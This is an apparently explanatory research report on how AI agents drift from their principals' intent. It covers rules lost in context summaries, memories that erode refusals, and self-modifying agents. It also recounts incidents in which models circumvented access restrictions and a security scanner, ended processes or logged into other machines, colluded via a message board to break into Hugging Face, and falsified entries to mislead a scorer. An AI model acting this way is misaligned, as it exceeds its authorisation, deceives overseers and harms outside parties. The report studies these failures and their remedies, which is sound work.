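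Salle and colleagues found this pattern in 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat dataset. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, then checked whether the next summary still conveyed each one. About 81 per cent survived. Summaries lost only 6 per cent of the feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions on how to work and 37 per cent of the limits on what to change. A stricter check by a model from a different family put the overall loss at 24.5 per cent, but feature requirements still survived best.

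The team suggests that summaries lose rules because the model selects what it needs to continue the task, and it needs the rules only to continue correctly. Asking the model to include the rules does not fully solve this. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a command-line program from its executable and documentation. The user's first message forbids copying the original, using the internet, and submitting anything derived from the original. Although OpenCode's summarisation prompt asks for constraints, the summaries had lost an average of about one of the three rules after the first compaction and nearly two by the tenth.

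On average, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The two GPT models also compacted far more often, so most of the runs that reached a tenth compaction probably came from the models that were losing more rules from the start. This makes the rise in omissions over successive compactions harder to interpret.

Task scores are a weak indicator of such losses. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction trigger between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and saw no meaningful change in performance. GPT-5.3-Codex, which is older and has a smaller context window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the research-paper benchmark when it compacted earliest, but its scores on ProgramBench stayed roughly level. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether twelve frontier models can still complete the original task after compaction,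 so it detects a lost rule only if the rule affects completion.

### Do agents break the rules they lose?

Chen (2026) tested this directly in *Governance Decay*. Each simulated session starts with a rule, continues with harmless work, and ends with a request that the agent can fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's last tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an address outside the company. Each of seven models attempted nine tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes, or 189 per condition.

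No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30 per cent of episodes. Agents never given the rule did the forbidden thing 47 per cent of the time, so compaction removed about two-thirds of the rule's effect. Rates for individual models ranged from 0 per cent for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

For five of the models, a language-model judge also checked whether the compacted context still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule when it was present (90 episodes), but broke it 38 per cent of the time when it was missing (315 episodes). These counts include episodes in which Chen had added text to the history to crowd out the rule or influence the summary.

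A further test on GLM-5.1 gives better evidence that omitting a rule from the summary causes the agent to break it. The agent broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when the summary omitted it, but never after Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of that history cannot explain the violations.

The loss mattered much more for rules specific to one organisation. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for five such rules, including a $100 spending limit and a requirement to write emails in English. They rose by only 6 points for four general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, because models have already learned in training to refuse many of those requests. Nearly all of the furniture company's rules are specific to it, and a model could not have learned from training that,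 for example, this company requires a second signature above €3,000.

The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. Chen had three models write summaries for themselves and for each other, with 15 episodes for each pair, and recorded how often the agent broke the rule:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
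| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rule in 7 per cent of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. The average rate across agents ranged from 9 to 60 per cent, depending on which model wrote the summaries. The average rate across summarisers ranged from 29 to 55 per cent, depending on which model acted on them, so the acting model still makes a considerable difference.

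These rates are not estimates for ordinary use. The tasks are invented, each session ends with a request for the forbidden act, and the instructions tell the agent to respond with a single tool call, which leaves it little opportunity to ask before acting. Chen also made compaction aggressive by limiting the summary to very few words.

Wang and colleagues used a more natural task, based on an incident in February 2026 in which an agent reportedly began deleting a user's emails after compaction. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction. The researchers then continued each of 20 compacted sessions in five ways, using phrases such as "keep going". In 30 of these 100 continuations, the agent deleted emails without permission. It did so in 28 of the 75 where the summary had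 lost the rule (about 37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8 per cent). The first rate is close to Chen's 38 per cent, although the experiment used only 20 separate summaries.

On ProgramBench and in the real coding sessions, the effect is much less certain. Salle and colleagues counted how often ProgramBench agents broke a rule between one compaction and the next, excluding runs that broke a rule before their first compaction. Agents broke missing rules in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 per cent) and surviving rules in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 per cent). In the SWE-chat sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 missing constraints that became relevant again (29 per cent) and 26 of the 137 surviving ones (19 per cent). Both differences could easily be chance (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28), and the researchers don't claim that dropped rules cause violations.

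Compaction cannot be the main reason Opus 4.6 broke ProgramBench's rules. It broke them in 12 runs, and in 10 of those it did so before any compaction. The two GPT models mostly broke rules after a summary had omitted them, but their summaries omit most rules most of the time, so this timing would be likely even if the omissions had no effect.

The experiments are compatible, because a lost rule does harm only if an occasion to break it arises. Chen's design guarantees such an occasion. In the SWE-chat sessions, half of the lost constraints that the researchers could follow up never became relevant again. If the difference between 29 and 19 per cent is real, then compaction caused an extra violation for about

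0.19 × 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.01

of all constraints. With about six constraints per session, that is roughly one extra violation in every 17 sessions. For a formatting preference this hardly matters, but it would be a serious rate for instructions about payments.

### Why survival rates differ between studies

| Study | Rules | Summarisers | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 invented constraints | mostly small or open-weight models | 17% on average |
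| Chen | one invented rule for each of nine tasks | five models with a tight word limit | 22% |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | three rules in the task | three frontier models | about 69% after the first compaction |
| Salle and colleagues, SWE-chat | 269 constraints from real users | models in Claude Code | 81% |

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts as a constraint. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints are feature requirements, which summaries keep best. Wang and colleagues study only side constraints, which limit how the agent works without changing its goal. The survival rate in SWE-chat drops to about 64 per cent when it covers only working instructions and limits on scope.

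The average of 17 per cent also covers a very wide range of results, from eight compaction methods in three settings. Two of the methods don't write summaries. One keeps the last five turns, the other deletes individual words, and both lost almost every rule. By contrast, when GPT-5.4-mini used a summary template with a section for constraints, it kept 98 per cent of the rules in research sessions, but only 7 per cent in the chat setting. The chat histories are many separate conversations that the researchers joined by topic, so a summariser might reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as no longer in force.

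Whether a rule survives also depends on the length of the history and the rule's position in it. In sessions where agents used tools, the survival rate reached about 90 per cent for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as histories grew longer. In one set of 100,000-token histories, the summariser kept 36 per cent of rules from the first user message, 57 per cent from the middle and 80 per cent from the last message. Wang and colleagues put the rule in the first message by default, which is the natural place for a standing instruction. Calling the rule "an important constraint" helped somewhat, as did repeating it.

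Finally, a shorter summary has less room for rules. When Chen reduced the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the survival rate for rules fell from 88 to 23 per cent. That range covers most of the differences in the table, so the survival rate in one scaffold is a poor guide to the rate in another, even with the same model.

Retention was low for real rules as well as invented ones. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that developers had written in bug reports and feature requests, and no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of them. The agents had sometimes repeated a constraint while working, which gave the method another opportunity to include it in the summary.

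### Summaries also add instructions

A summary can also introduce instructions that nobody gave. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 include a request for decisions or next steps. The summariser then has to work out a plan, which the agent later reads alongside established facts with nothing to distinguish the two.

Two researchers examined 667 summaries from agents performing everyday tasks in simulated apps. About 68 per cent of the to-do items and 86 per cent of the items listed as pending user requests had no source in the tools' outputs or the previous summary. These shares are upper bounds, because the automatic judge sometimes missed a source. In one task, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with film titles "as per their request". The summary said only to send the list of films, so the agent sent every title it had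 found, including those the friend had not asked for.

Of 35 failed runs, 29 ended in an action that carried out a specific entry in a summary, and in 15 of those the entry had changed the meaning of the task. The original instruction was still in the context, word for word, in all of them. Keeping an instruction is not enough if the summary also contains a more specific but mistaken version. Agents with the full history completed more tasks (84 per cent against 77 on one test set), but the tracing does not prove that the failed runs would have succeeded with it.

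Min and Chen check each summary before the agent reads it and remove entries that have no source. This increased the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 per cent. The check has to run at every compaction because the summariser writes about four new unsupported entries each time.

### Putting the rules back

The most direct remedy, which Chen calls Constraint Pinning, is to keep the rules outside the summary and insert them again after every compaction. The scaffold stores each rule in a protected list, copies it unchanged into the new context, and checks that it is still there. In the main experiment, this brought violations back to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens to the context. It did not make the agents too cautious, as they completed 99 per cent of the permitted versions of the tasks, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was in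 an uncompacted history.

Wang and colleagues use a small language model to read each user message, pick out any lasting constraint and add it to a register. This kept between 90 and 95 per cent of the constraints, depending on the setting, and agents chose the compliant action in 93 to 96 per cent of tests. Asking the summariser to preserve every constraint was much less effective. In the chat setting, it raised the share of constraints kept from 1 to 25 per cent for one model and from 3 to 38 per cent for another.

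Re-insertion works only for stated rules. Chen leaves implicit constraints out of scope, and no register would contain the furniture company's unspoken wish not to pay for missing timber. Wang and colleagues' register covers only what users type, so it would also miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened with a tool.

Users can also withdraw rules. If the finance manager lifts the ban on emailing the timber merchant, the scaffold has to remove it from the list, or the agent will keep obeying it. The extraction method above adds new rules and skips duplicates, but leaves open how to handle withdrawn ones.

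An agent may break a rule even when the rule is still in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated "don't act until I tell you to" in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. In one case, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The compliance rate of 93 to 96 per cent comes from an easier test, a choice between two answers with the rule placed immediately before the question, so it doesn't show whether an agent would still comply fifty steps later.

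### Experience carries over into later runs

An agent with long-term memory stores notes on what worked in a task and retrieves those that seem relevant in later tasks. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes several ways this memory can go wrong. Repeated summarising can distort a fact or exaggerate a preference. For example, "The manager likes to pay small suppliers early" might become "pay small suppliers early" and, after another revision, "pay small suppliers immediately". An agent can also store a clumsy workaround and keep using it after the original problem has gone. The paper proposes measuring drift as the distance between the stored memory and a correct reference record, but it reports no measurements.

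In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a standard set of programming problems three times and store the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests to write harmful code before it had any memory, but 54.4 per cent with the stored strategies in its context. Nobody had retrained the model, and the strategies came from ordinary bug fixing.

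In another test, the researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent remembered its ratings. Its answers to ten test questions stayed safe until round 60, when their safety collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. This is a single simulation, but it shows that drift caused by memory can be abrupt.

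The team also wrote 40 cases by hand in which past success pointed towards the wrong action. Several leading models followed the misleading history in more than 60 per cent of them, and none of these models acted unsafely without a memory. Because the researchers chose histories that would mislead, the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary notes mislead models.

The coding result may instead be due to context length, since stored notes make the context longer and that alone might weaken refusals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, using agents that browsed websites or did simulated household tasks. All the stored experience came from harmless tasks. The researchers compared how often agents with these memories carried out harmful requests with how often agents did so when their system prompt contained other text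 of the same length instead.

| Harmful web tasks carried out | No memory | With memory | Extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

So the content of the memories accounts for most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues explain that the memories describe how to complete tasks but never when to stop. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless on its own. None of the seven models in the study returned to its original level of safety as experience accumulated.

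But some of the change reflects greater competence. The researchers read cases in which an agent had become unsafe and found that in some, the memory had only corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it would previously have botched. This accounted for 39 per cent of the household cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a safety score counts failures caused by formatting errors as safe behaviour, it will get worse as the agent becomes more capable.

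Two simple remedies help only partly. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. When Zhao and colleagues let agents store their refusals along with their successes, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but began to refuse harmless ones. The invoice agent might similarly become more inclined to pay if its memory is full of smooth payments, or send everything to the finance manager if it is full of escalations.

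### Agents that change their own parts

Some agents can revise more than their notes. Shao and colleagues describe an agent as a model, a memory, a set of tools and a workflow, which together make up θ. After each task, an update rule f uses the record of the run τ and the feedback r to produce a new version:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The feedback usually measures success at the task. If it does not also measure safety, the update has no reason to preserve it.

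In one case, an optimiser redesigned a coding agent's workflow. The version that scored best on programming made three attempts at each problem and combined the results. The combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. The share of harmful coding requests the agent refused fell from 36 to 6 per cent, although the design looks harmless.

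Training models on exercises they had generated themselves had a similar effect. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, and the two that they tracked over 200 training steps declined gradually. One model scored 59.5 per cent on safety after this training, and a further round of safety training raised its score only to 62.75 per cent.

An agent can also write a tool for a safe task and reuse it where it is unsafe. In one test, the agent first had to extract files from an archive, and then from another archive that might contain file paths leading outside the intended folder. Across 25 such pairs, eight models acted unsafely in the second task an average of 65.5 per cent of the time. Some tools were flawed from the start, while others were sound but the agent omitted a check that the new situation required. The researchers designed each pair around a known vulnerability,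 so the rate measures how poorly agents recognise such situations, not how often they arise.

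## How do agents come to act outside what was intended?

An agent can do something its principal never wanted even when nothing is wrong with its weights, memory or summaries. The invoice agent paid for missing timber on its first morning, before anything had time to change. Fixing such a gap requires finding where the principal's intent was lost, which can happen at several points.

### Four routes to one wrong payment

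Suppose an email gives a new bank account number for a supplier, and the invoice agent pays €6,000 into that account. The supplier has never heard of the account. The finance manager would have wanted somebody to confirm the number first.

Perhaps nobody told the agent to confirm new numbers. In their review of agent security, *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen and colleagues point out that conventional security relies on someone defining acceptable behaviour before deployment. But people often give agents instructions that don't fully specify what they intend, so the agent has to fill the gap while it works.

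Alternatively, the finance manager stated the rule at nine in the morning, but a compaction at eleven left it out of the summary. Or the rule may have stayed in the context, but the agent gave more weight to something else there. If the agent reads in the email that tomorrow's delivery depends on payment today, it may pay despite the rule, much as some coding agents dropped an efficiency rule after reading warnings about security.

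Finally, the company may have allowed every step the agent took, from reading emails and looking up bank details to scheduling payments of this size. A control that checks each call against the agent's permissions will then not detect the fault, which is a missing confirmation between two permitted calls.

These explanations can overlap. An agent may make an unintended payment because it lost or never received a rule, while no control stops the payment because every step was permitted. An investigator therefore needs both the list of tool calls and the agent's full context at the moment of payment.

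*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, distinguishes between where a failure becomes visible and where someone made it possible. If a company's agent makes a wrong payment in June, the failure becomes visible while the agent is working, but its origin may be the model's training, the broad permissions the company granted in January, or a later, untested change to a tool. If the company treats the payment as a lapse in the agent's reasoning, it may rewrite the prompt and leave the permissions unchanged.

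### A validation step that never happened

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest published example of permitted steps adding up to a forbidden run. It studies skills, which are bundles of instructions, scripts and tools that vendors ship for agents to use. A skill usually comes with rules in ordinary language, such as "ask before deleting". In most deployments, nothing else enforces these rules if the agent doesn't follow them.

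In the example, based on a recorded benchmark run, an agent processes video from a car's dashboard camera to mark which objects are moving. It outputs these markings as images called masks, which a self-driving system would use to plan its route. The camera moves with the car, so everything in the video appears to move. The agent first estimates the camera's motion and compensates for it. Whatever still moves is a pedestrian or another vehicle.

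The agent had to follow four rules. It had to sample six frames per second, compensate for the camera's motion before making the masks, validate its output files before delivering them, and validate any intermediate result that required validation before another step used it. The agent sampled at the right rate, estimated M, made the mask from M, ran a format check on the mask and delivered it. It followed the first three rules but broke the fourth, because it never validated M. An error in M would carry over into the mask, which would still pass the format check, and the car could then treat a pedestrian as background.

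Li and colleagues write the broken rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In plainer symbols, for any result x and any time t,

if x requires validation and a step uses x at t, then some step validated x at an earlier time s < t

A filter that checks each call separately cannot enforce the requirement to validate M before making the mask from it. The call that makes the mask is identical whether or not M was validated, so the filter has to allow it in both cases or block it in both. To distinguish the two cases, a control has to record earlier steps and which file each one applied to, because validating the mask does not count as validating M. An agent intent on finishing can confuse the two checks and conclude that it has complied.

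In 216 runs with skills from vendors such as NVIDIA, Databricks and Trail of Bits, the monitor found 34 confirmed violations, or about 16 per cent. One came from a defect in how NVIDIA's skills fit together, which the maintainer acknowledged. The count includes only runs that the monitor flagged, and the monitor checks only tool calls, so it would miss anything that happens inside a script. But breaking a written rule is not always harmful, since an unvalidated estimate, for example, may still be accurate.

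Steps that are harmless once can also cause harm when repeated. Chen and colleagues call this side-effect amplification in *Clawed and Dangerous*. One polite reminder to a supplier is fine, but an agent that sends forty in an afternoon may ruin the furniture company's relationship with that supplier.

### Permission and purpose

The invoice agent has permission to look up any supplier's bank details, because it cannot pay without them. If it looks up the timber merchant's account in order to answer a stranger's email, it makes the same call with the same permission. Copty and colleagues therefore treat authorisation as the weaker condition. It settles whether an agent may use a tool, whereas their own condition, intent preservation, also requires the use to serve the job for which the organisation deployed the agent. If A is the set of actions the agent may take and C(h) is the set that also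 fits its purpose after history h, then

C(h) ⊆ A

The permissions in A usually stay fixed for the whole run, while C(h) can change at every step. C(h) also differs between agents. For example, analysing a malicious prompt is legitimate work for a security agent but not for one that plans holidays, even if both can open the file containing the prompt.

The company could narrow A to bring it closer to C(h), for instance by allowing a look-up only when a matched invoice is waiting for payment. That would prevent the disclosure to the stranger. But the permission system would need to track which invoices the agent has matched, and each further refinement would copy another of the company's business rules into it. Nobody could finish writing these rules for an instruction as broad as "look after our suppliers".

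Permissions can also be much broader than the actions that use them. Chen, Liu and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. Clicking a button is a small action, but if the button confirms the deletion of a folder, the click uses the user's full authority to delete.

Copty and colleagues tested whether their intent profile, a summary of an agent's mission, permitted tasks and limits, helps a detector recognise violations. The detector judged more than 10,000 completed runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agent security. The probability that it rated a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one was 0.843 with no information about the agent, 0.897 with the agent's raw configuration and 0.949 with the profile. So a detector can recognise most bad runs without information about the agent's purpose, but the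 profile removed about two-thirds of the remaining ranking errors.

The profile made a larger difference for honest requests that fell outside an agent's job. On a second test with 887 samples, the detector's F1 score for these requests, which combines how many it finds with how often its flags are correct, rose from 8 to 76 per cent. A language model had written the samples from a plan that fixed the correct labels in advance, and the profiles came from the policies in those same samples. Real company policies are more scattered and contradictory, so the gain in practice may well be smaller.

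### Whose intent?

None of this requires an agent to have intentions. Copty and colleagues take intent from the organisation's documents, and their detector compares the agent's conduct with those documents. They assume that the documents are authentic, but not that they are complete or consistent. A principal's unwritten wishes also count towards intent divergence, and these are people's intentions too. For example, the finance manager would have refused to pay for the missing timber if anyone had asked.

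Incident reports describe what agents "believed" or "wanted" based on the chain of thought, the text that many models write before they act. This text is good evidence of whether an agent forgot a rule or gave other considerations more weight. For example, an agent that writes "this is probably out of scope" and then goes ahead has not lost the rule from its context. The text is weaker evidence of why the agent went ahead, since it may not include everything that influenced the action.

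### A model told to post only to Slack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI gave it a public benchmark, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, an office chat service, but under the benchmark's own instructions, entrants should submit results publicly on GitHub.

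The model found a real improvement and spent an hour getting past restrictions meant to block outside access, which earlier models had given up on doing. It then submitted its result to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 produced one of the six while a third company was evaluating the model. The submission could not be usefully withdrawn, although its only obvious harm was giving away OpenAI's result.

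The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the one from the benchmark. OpenAI does not say whether the Slack instruction was still in the context by then. It does say that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember better kept the new model aligned for longer. The model may therefore have lost the Slack instruction or given it less weight than the benchmark's, and these two problems would need different fixes.

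In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI uses this case to argue that a series of acceptable-looking steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. The case fits that argument imperfectly, because the scanner had blocked one of the steps.

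OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and then replayed a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. Some of the actions they missed are the closest examples in these reports to ordinary workplace mishaps. In one session, after a computing resource disappeared, the model began logging in to its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to log in to colleagues' machines, for no good reason. In another, after its file searches froze, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on the machine. The command timed out before it took effect.

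The second case shows that an action can be permitted without being intended. Whoever set up the machine had allowed the model to stop processes, but someone who wants a frozen search cleared does not want everything else stopped too. OpenAI rated these incidents low in severity. They also happened in a replay with new safeguards, which reproduces the original conditions only imperfectly.

OpenAI does not publish the number of sessions, either for the original period or for the replay. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, which is hard to interpret without that number. If none of n independent runs shows a failure, the true failure rate could still, with 95 per cent confidence, be as high as about

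3 / n

After 100 clean runs, that is 3 per cent. After 10,000, it is 0.03 per cent.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent attacks a test program and retrieves a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. The agents were authorized to attack the program through one specified weakness and were told that any other approach would fail. OpenAI intended them to work separately.

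Instead, some of them set up a shared message board, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, saying its own customers' data was unaffected.

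The most detailed account of the agents' conduct is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff worked on this at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their figures refer to several different groups:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents launched on ExploitGym | tens of thousands |
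| Agents that used the main message board | about 1,200 |
| Agents that took part in the attack | about 700 |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533, of which over 90% joined |
| Transcripts reviewed | about 1,300 |
| Transcripts with clear signs of falsified entries | at least 96 |

The share of agents that joined is more than 90 per cent, about 58 per cent, or at most 3.5 per cent, depending on the denominator. The two higher figures are shares of agents that had already found the board. Only the lowest indicates how often an agent given such a task ended up attacking an outside company. It assumes that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, because METR could not publish the exact total.

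Statistically, the 700 agents are closer to a single event than to 700 separate trials. They read each other's messages, and some received orders from others, so one discovery could redirect hundreds of runs. The message board itself was less of a fluke, since agents had set up a different one about five hours earlier, and OpenAI traces such boards back to May.

METR found that the agents generally recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and continued because it might lead to a solution. An early report in Fortune (2026), published on 29 July, said the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have thought of this as cheating, but the transcripts contradict the second claim.

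According to METR, agents had worked out how to produce the expected flags within hours of setting up the board, so most of them no longer needed answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. METR therefore thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. In its report of the same day, OpenAI still names the search for solutions online as a main cause, though it agrees that many agents already had the right flag and continued because of the supposed check. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

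The right fix depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they broke in to steal answers, OpenAI could reduce the incentive by keeping answers off the internet. That would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers and were trying to make them look legitimate.

Another pressure came from the tasks themselves. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. These 198 account for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Counting each task once, an unsolved task was therefore

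(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved before. Agents with an impossible task and a very large budget for reasoning kept looking for another way, and the instructions gave them no acceptable way to stop.

METR describes several limits of its investigation. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact non-public information, although METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. The three researchers had six days to review transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens each, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. That model sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests, but it might have missed more careful falsification. The message board, OpenAI's own report and Hugging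 Face's records support the broad findings, but the exact percentages are less certain.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that, to test what models can do, the institute gives them access to the open internet and disables some safety filters. Some agents given a cybersecurity challenge to solve took action against real people and organisations.

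AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), reports 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, all unsuccessful, and knows of no real harm. The actions occurred in 10 runs, according to an AISI post quoted by Cyber Daily. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

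Of the three incidents, this one has the best count, because AISI reports both the number of runs that went wrong and the total. Ten of the 122 runs went wrong, or 8.2 per cent. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would overstate the share, since one run can contain several actions. The 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent if the runs were independent and alike, but they combine several models and two challenges. The 17 to 2 split is not enough to rank the two models without the number of attempts each made.

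The most immediate explanation is that nobody told the agents the rule. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI named five possible contributing factors, including that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". A human tester would hardly need to be told to leave strangers alone. But AISI had also disabled safeguards that the developers had built in, so the test can't show how the same models would have behaved under the same instructions with those safeguards on. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes the report as finding signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours" and says that the severity exceeded what AISI had anticipated. That finding is harder to attribute to a missing instruction alone.

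### Divergence, drift and missing denominators

These incidents are all cases of intent divergence. It is harder to establish whether any of them is also agentic drift, because that requires comparing the agent's conduct with its own earlier conduct. OpenAI's account of the Slack case describes one outcome and gives no earlier baseline for the same model. AISI's totals do not show whether agents were more likely to overstep late in a run than early on.

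The Hugging Face case comes closest to drift. Agents began with their assigned tasks, moved on to schemes for deceiving the scorer and ended up in another company's servers. One wrote that it had "diverged" from the original challenge. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent within hours on 11 July. But agents that arrived during the attack joined almost at once, so a long run was not necessary for an agent to take part. What they read on the board seems to have mattered more than how long they had been working. This is consistent with the trading experiments, where models inherited drift from another agent's history.

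OpenAI also found that out-of-bounds probing and unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. This change happened while the model was still under development, which is different from an approved agent changing after deployment.

None of the incidents shows how often agents in general overstep. Both large ones happened in cybersecurity tests, where the task is to break into something and the testers had switched off some protections. METR thinks OpenAI's usual filters would probably have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face. The mix of tasks also matters, as it did with the foreign invoices. If agents overstep mostly when a task is impossible, a benchmark in which 22 per cent of the tasks had never been solved will show more overstepping than a job with few such tasks. The furniture company's rate would depend on how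 many invoices the agent can't match and whether the agent has an easy way to hand those over.

Unlike the others, OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved during internal use that was meant to be routine. This weighs against dismissing all the cases as a by-product of permissive testing. However, OpenAI published only a few examples and did not say how many incidents there were in total.

Publication also depends on somebody noticing the incident. A team at OpenAI saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know about the board or its significance. OpenAI recorded its agents' runs and had its own monitoring software, yet the alert that led to the discovery came only on 19 July. The published incidents come from organisations that looked for problems, found something and chose to report it, and no one knows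 how many others did not look.

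## How is drift measured, and can it be told from ordinary variation?

Any two months of an agent's logs will differ, because sampling makes runs vary even when nothing has changed. Before calling a difference drift, evaluators have to record the agent's behaviour during an approved period, estimate how much it normally varies, and test whether later behaviour falls outside that range. A poor choice at any step can cause a false alarm or hide a real change.

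### Choosing a baseline and measuring the noise

The furniture company could compare the agent's June logs with a January baseline, but the invoices also differ between those months, so a difference in the logs may come from them instead of the agent. To rule this out, the company can run the agent on the same set of test invoices in both months. But the test set misses effects that occur only in live work, such as those of having several hundred earlier invoices in the context.

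For military command systems, Richard and colleagues propose running the system many times on the same task, with the same model version, configuration, tools and starting memory. The spread between runs would form a "variance floor", and testers would look for drift only in behaviour beyond it. The floor would depend on the type of scenario and what the system has stored in memory. They give no measured floors. They also warn that a steady overall success rate can hide large swings on individual tasks.

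Measuring the spread takes many runs. Suppose the agent handles 90 per cent of the test invoices correctly in January. If the company wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall to 80 per cent, and accepts a false alarm in 5 per cent of comparisons, it needs about 200 independent runs in each period. To notice a fall from 99 to 98 per cent, it needs about 2,300 in each. Research on agents often lacks this precision. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

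### Comparing tool calls

Someone has to judge whether an invoice was handled correctly, but the scaffold can log tool calls automatically. Suppose the invoice agent divides its calls as follows:

| Tool | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | 25% | 25% |
| Search purchase orders | 30% | 25% |
| Look up bank details | 20% | 20% |
| Schedule a payment | 20% | 15% |
| Send an email | 5% | 15% |

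The Kullback–Leibler divergence combines these differences into one number. With q for January's shares and p for June's, it is

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The inbox and bank details contribute nothing, because their shares are the same in both months. The other three tools contribute −0.066, −0.062 and 0.238, which add up to 0.110 bits. The measure has two awkward properties. Swapping the months gives a different answer (0.083), and the result is infinite if the agent uses a tool in June that it never used in January. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each month with their average, m:

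JS = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for months with no tool in common, and here it comes to 0.023.

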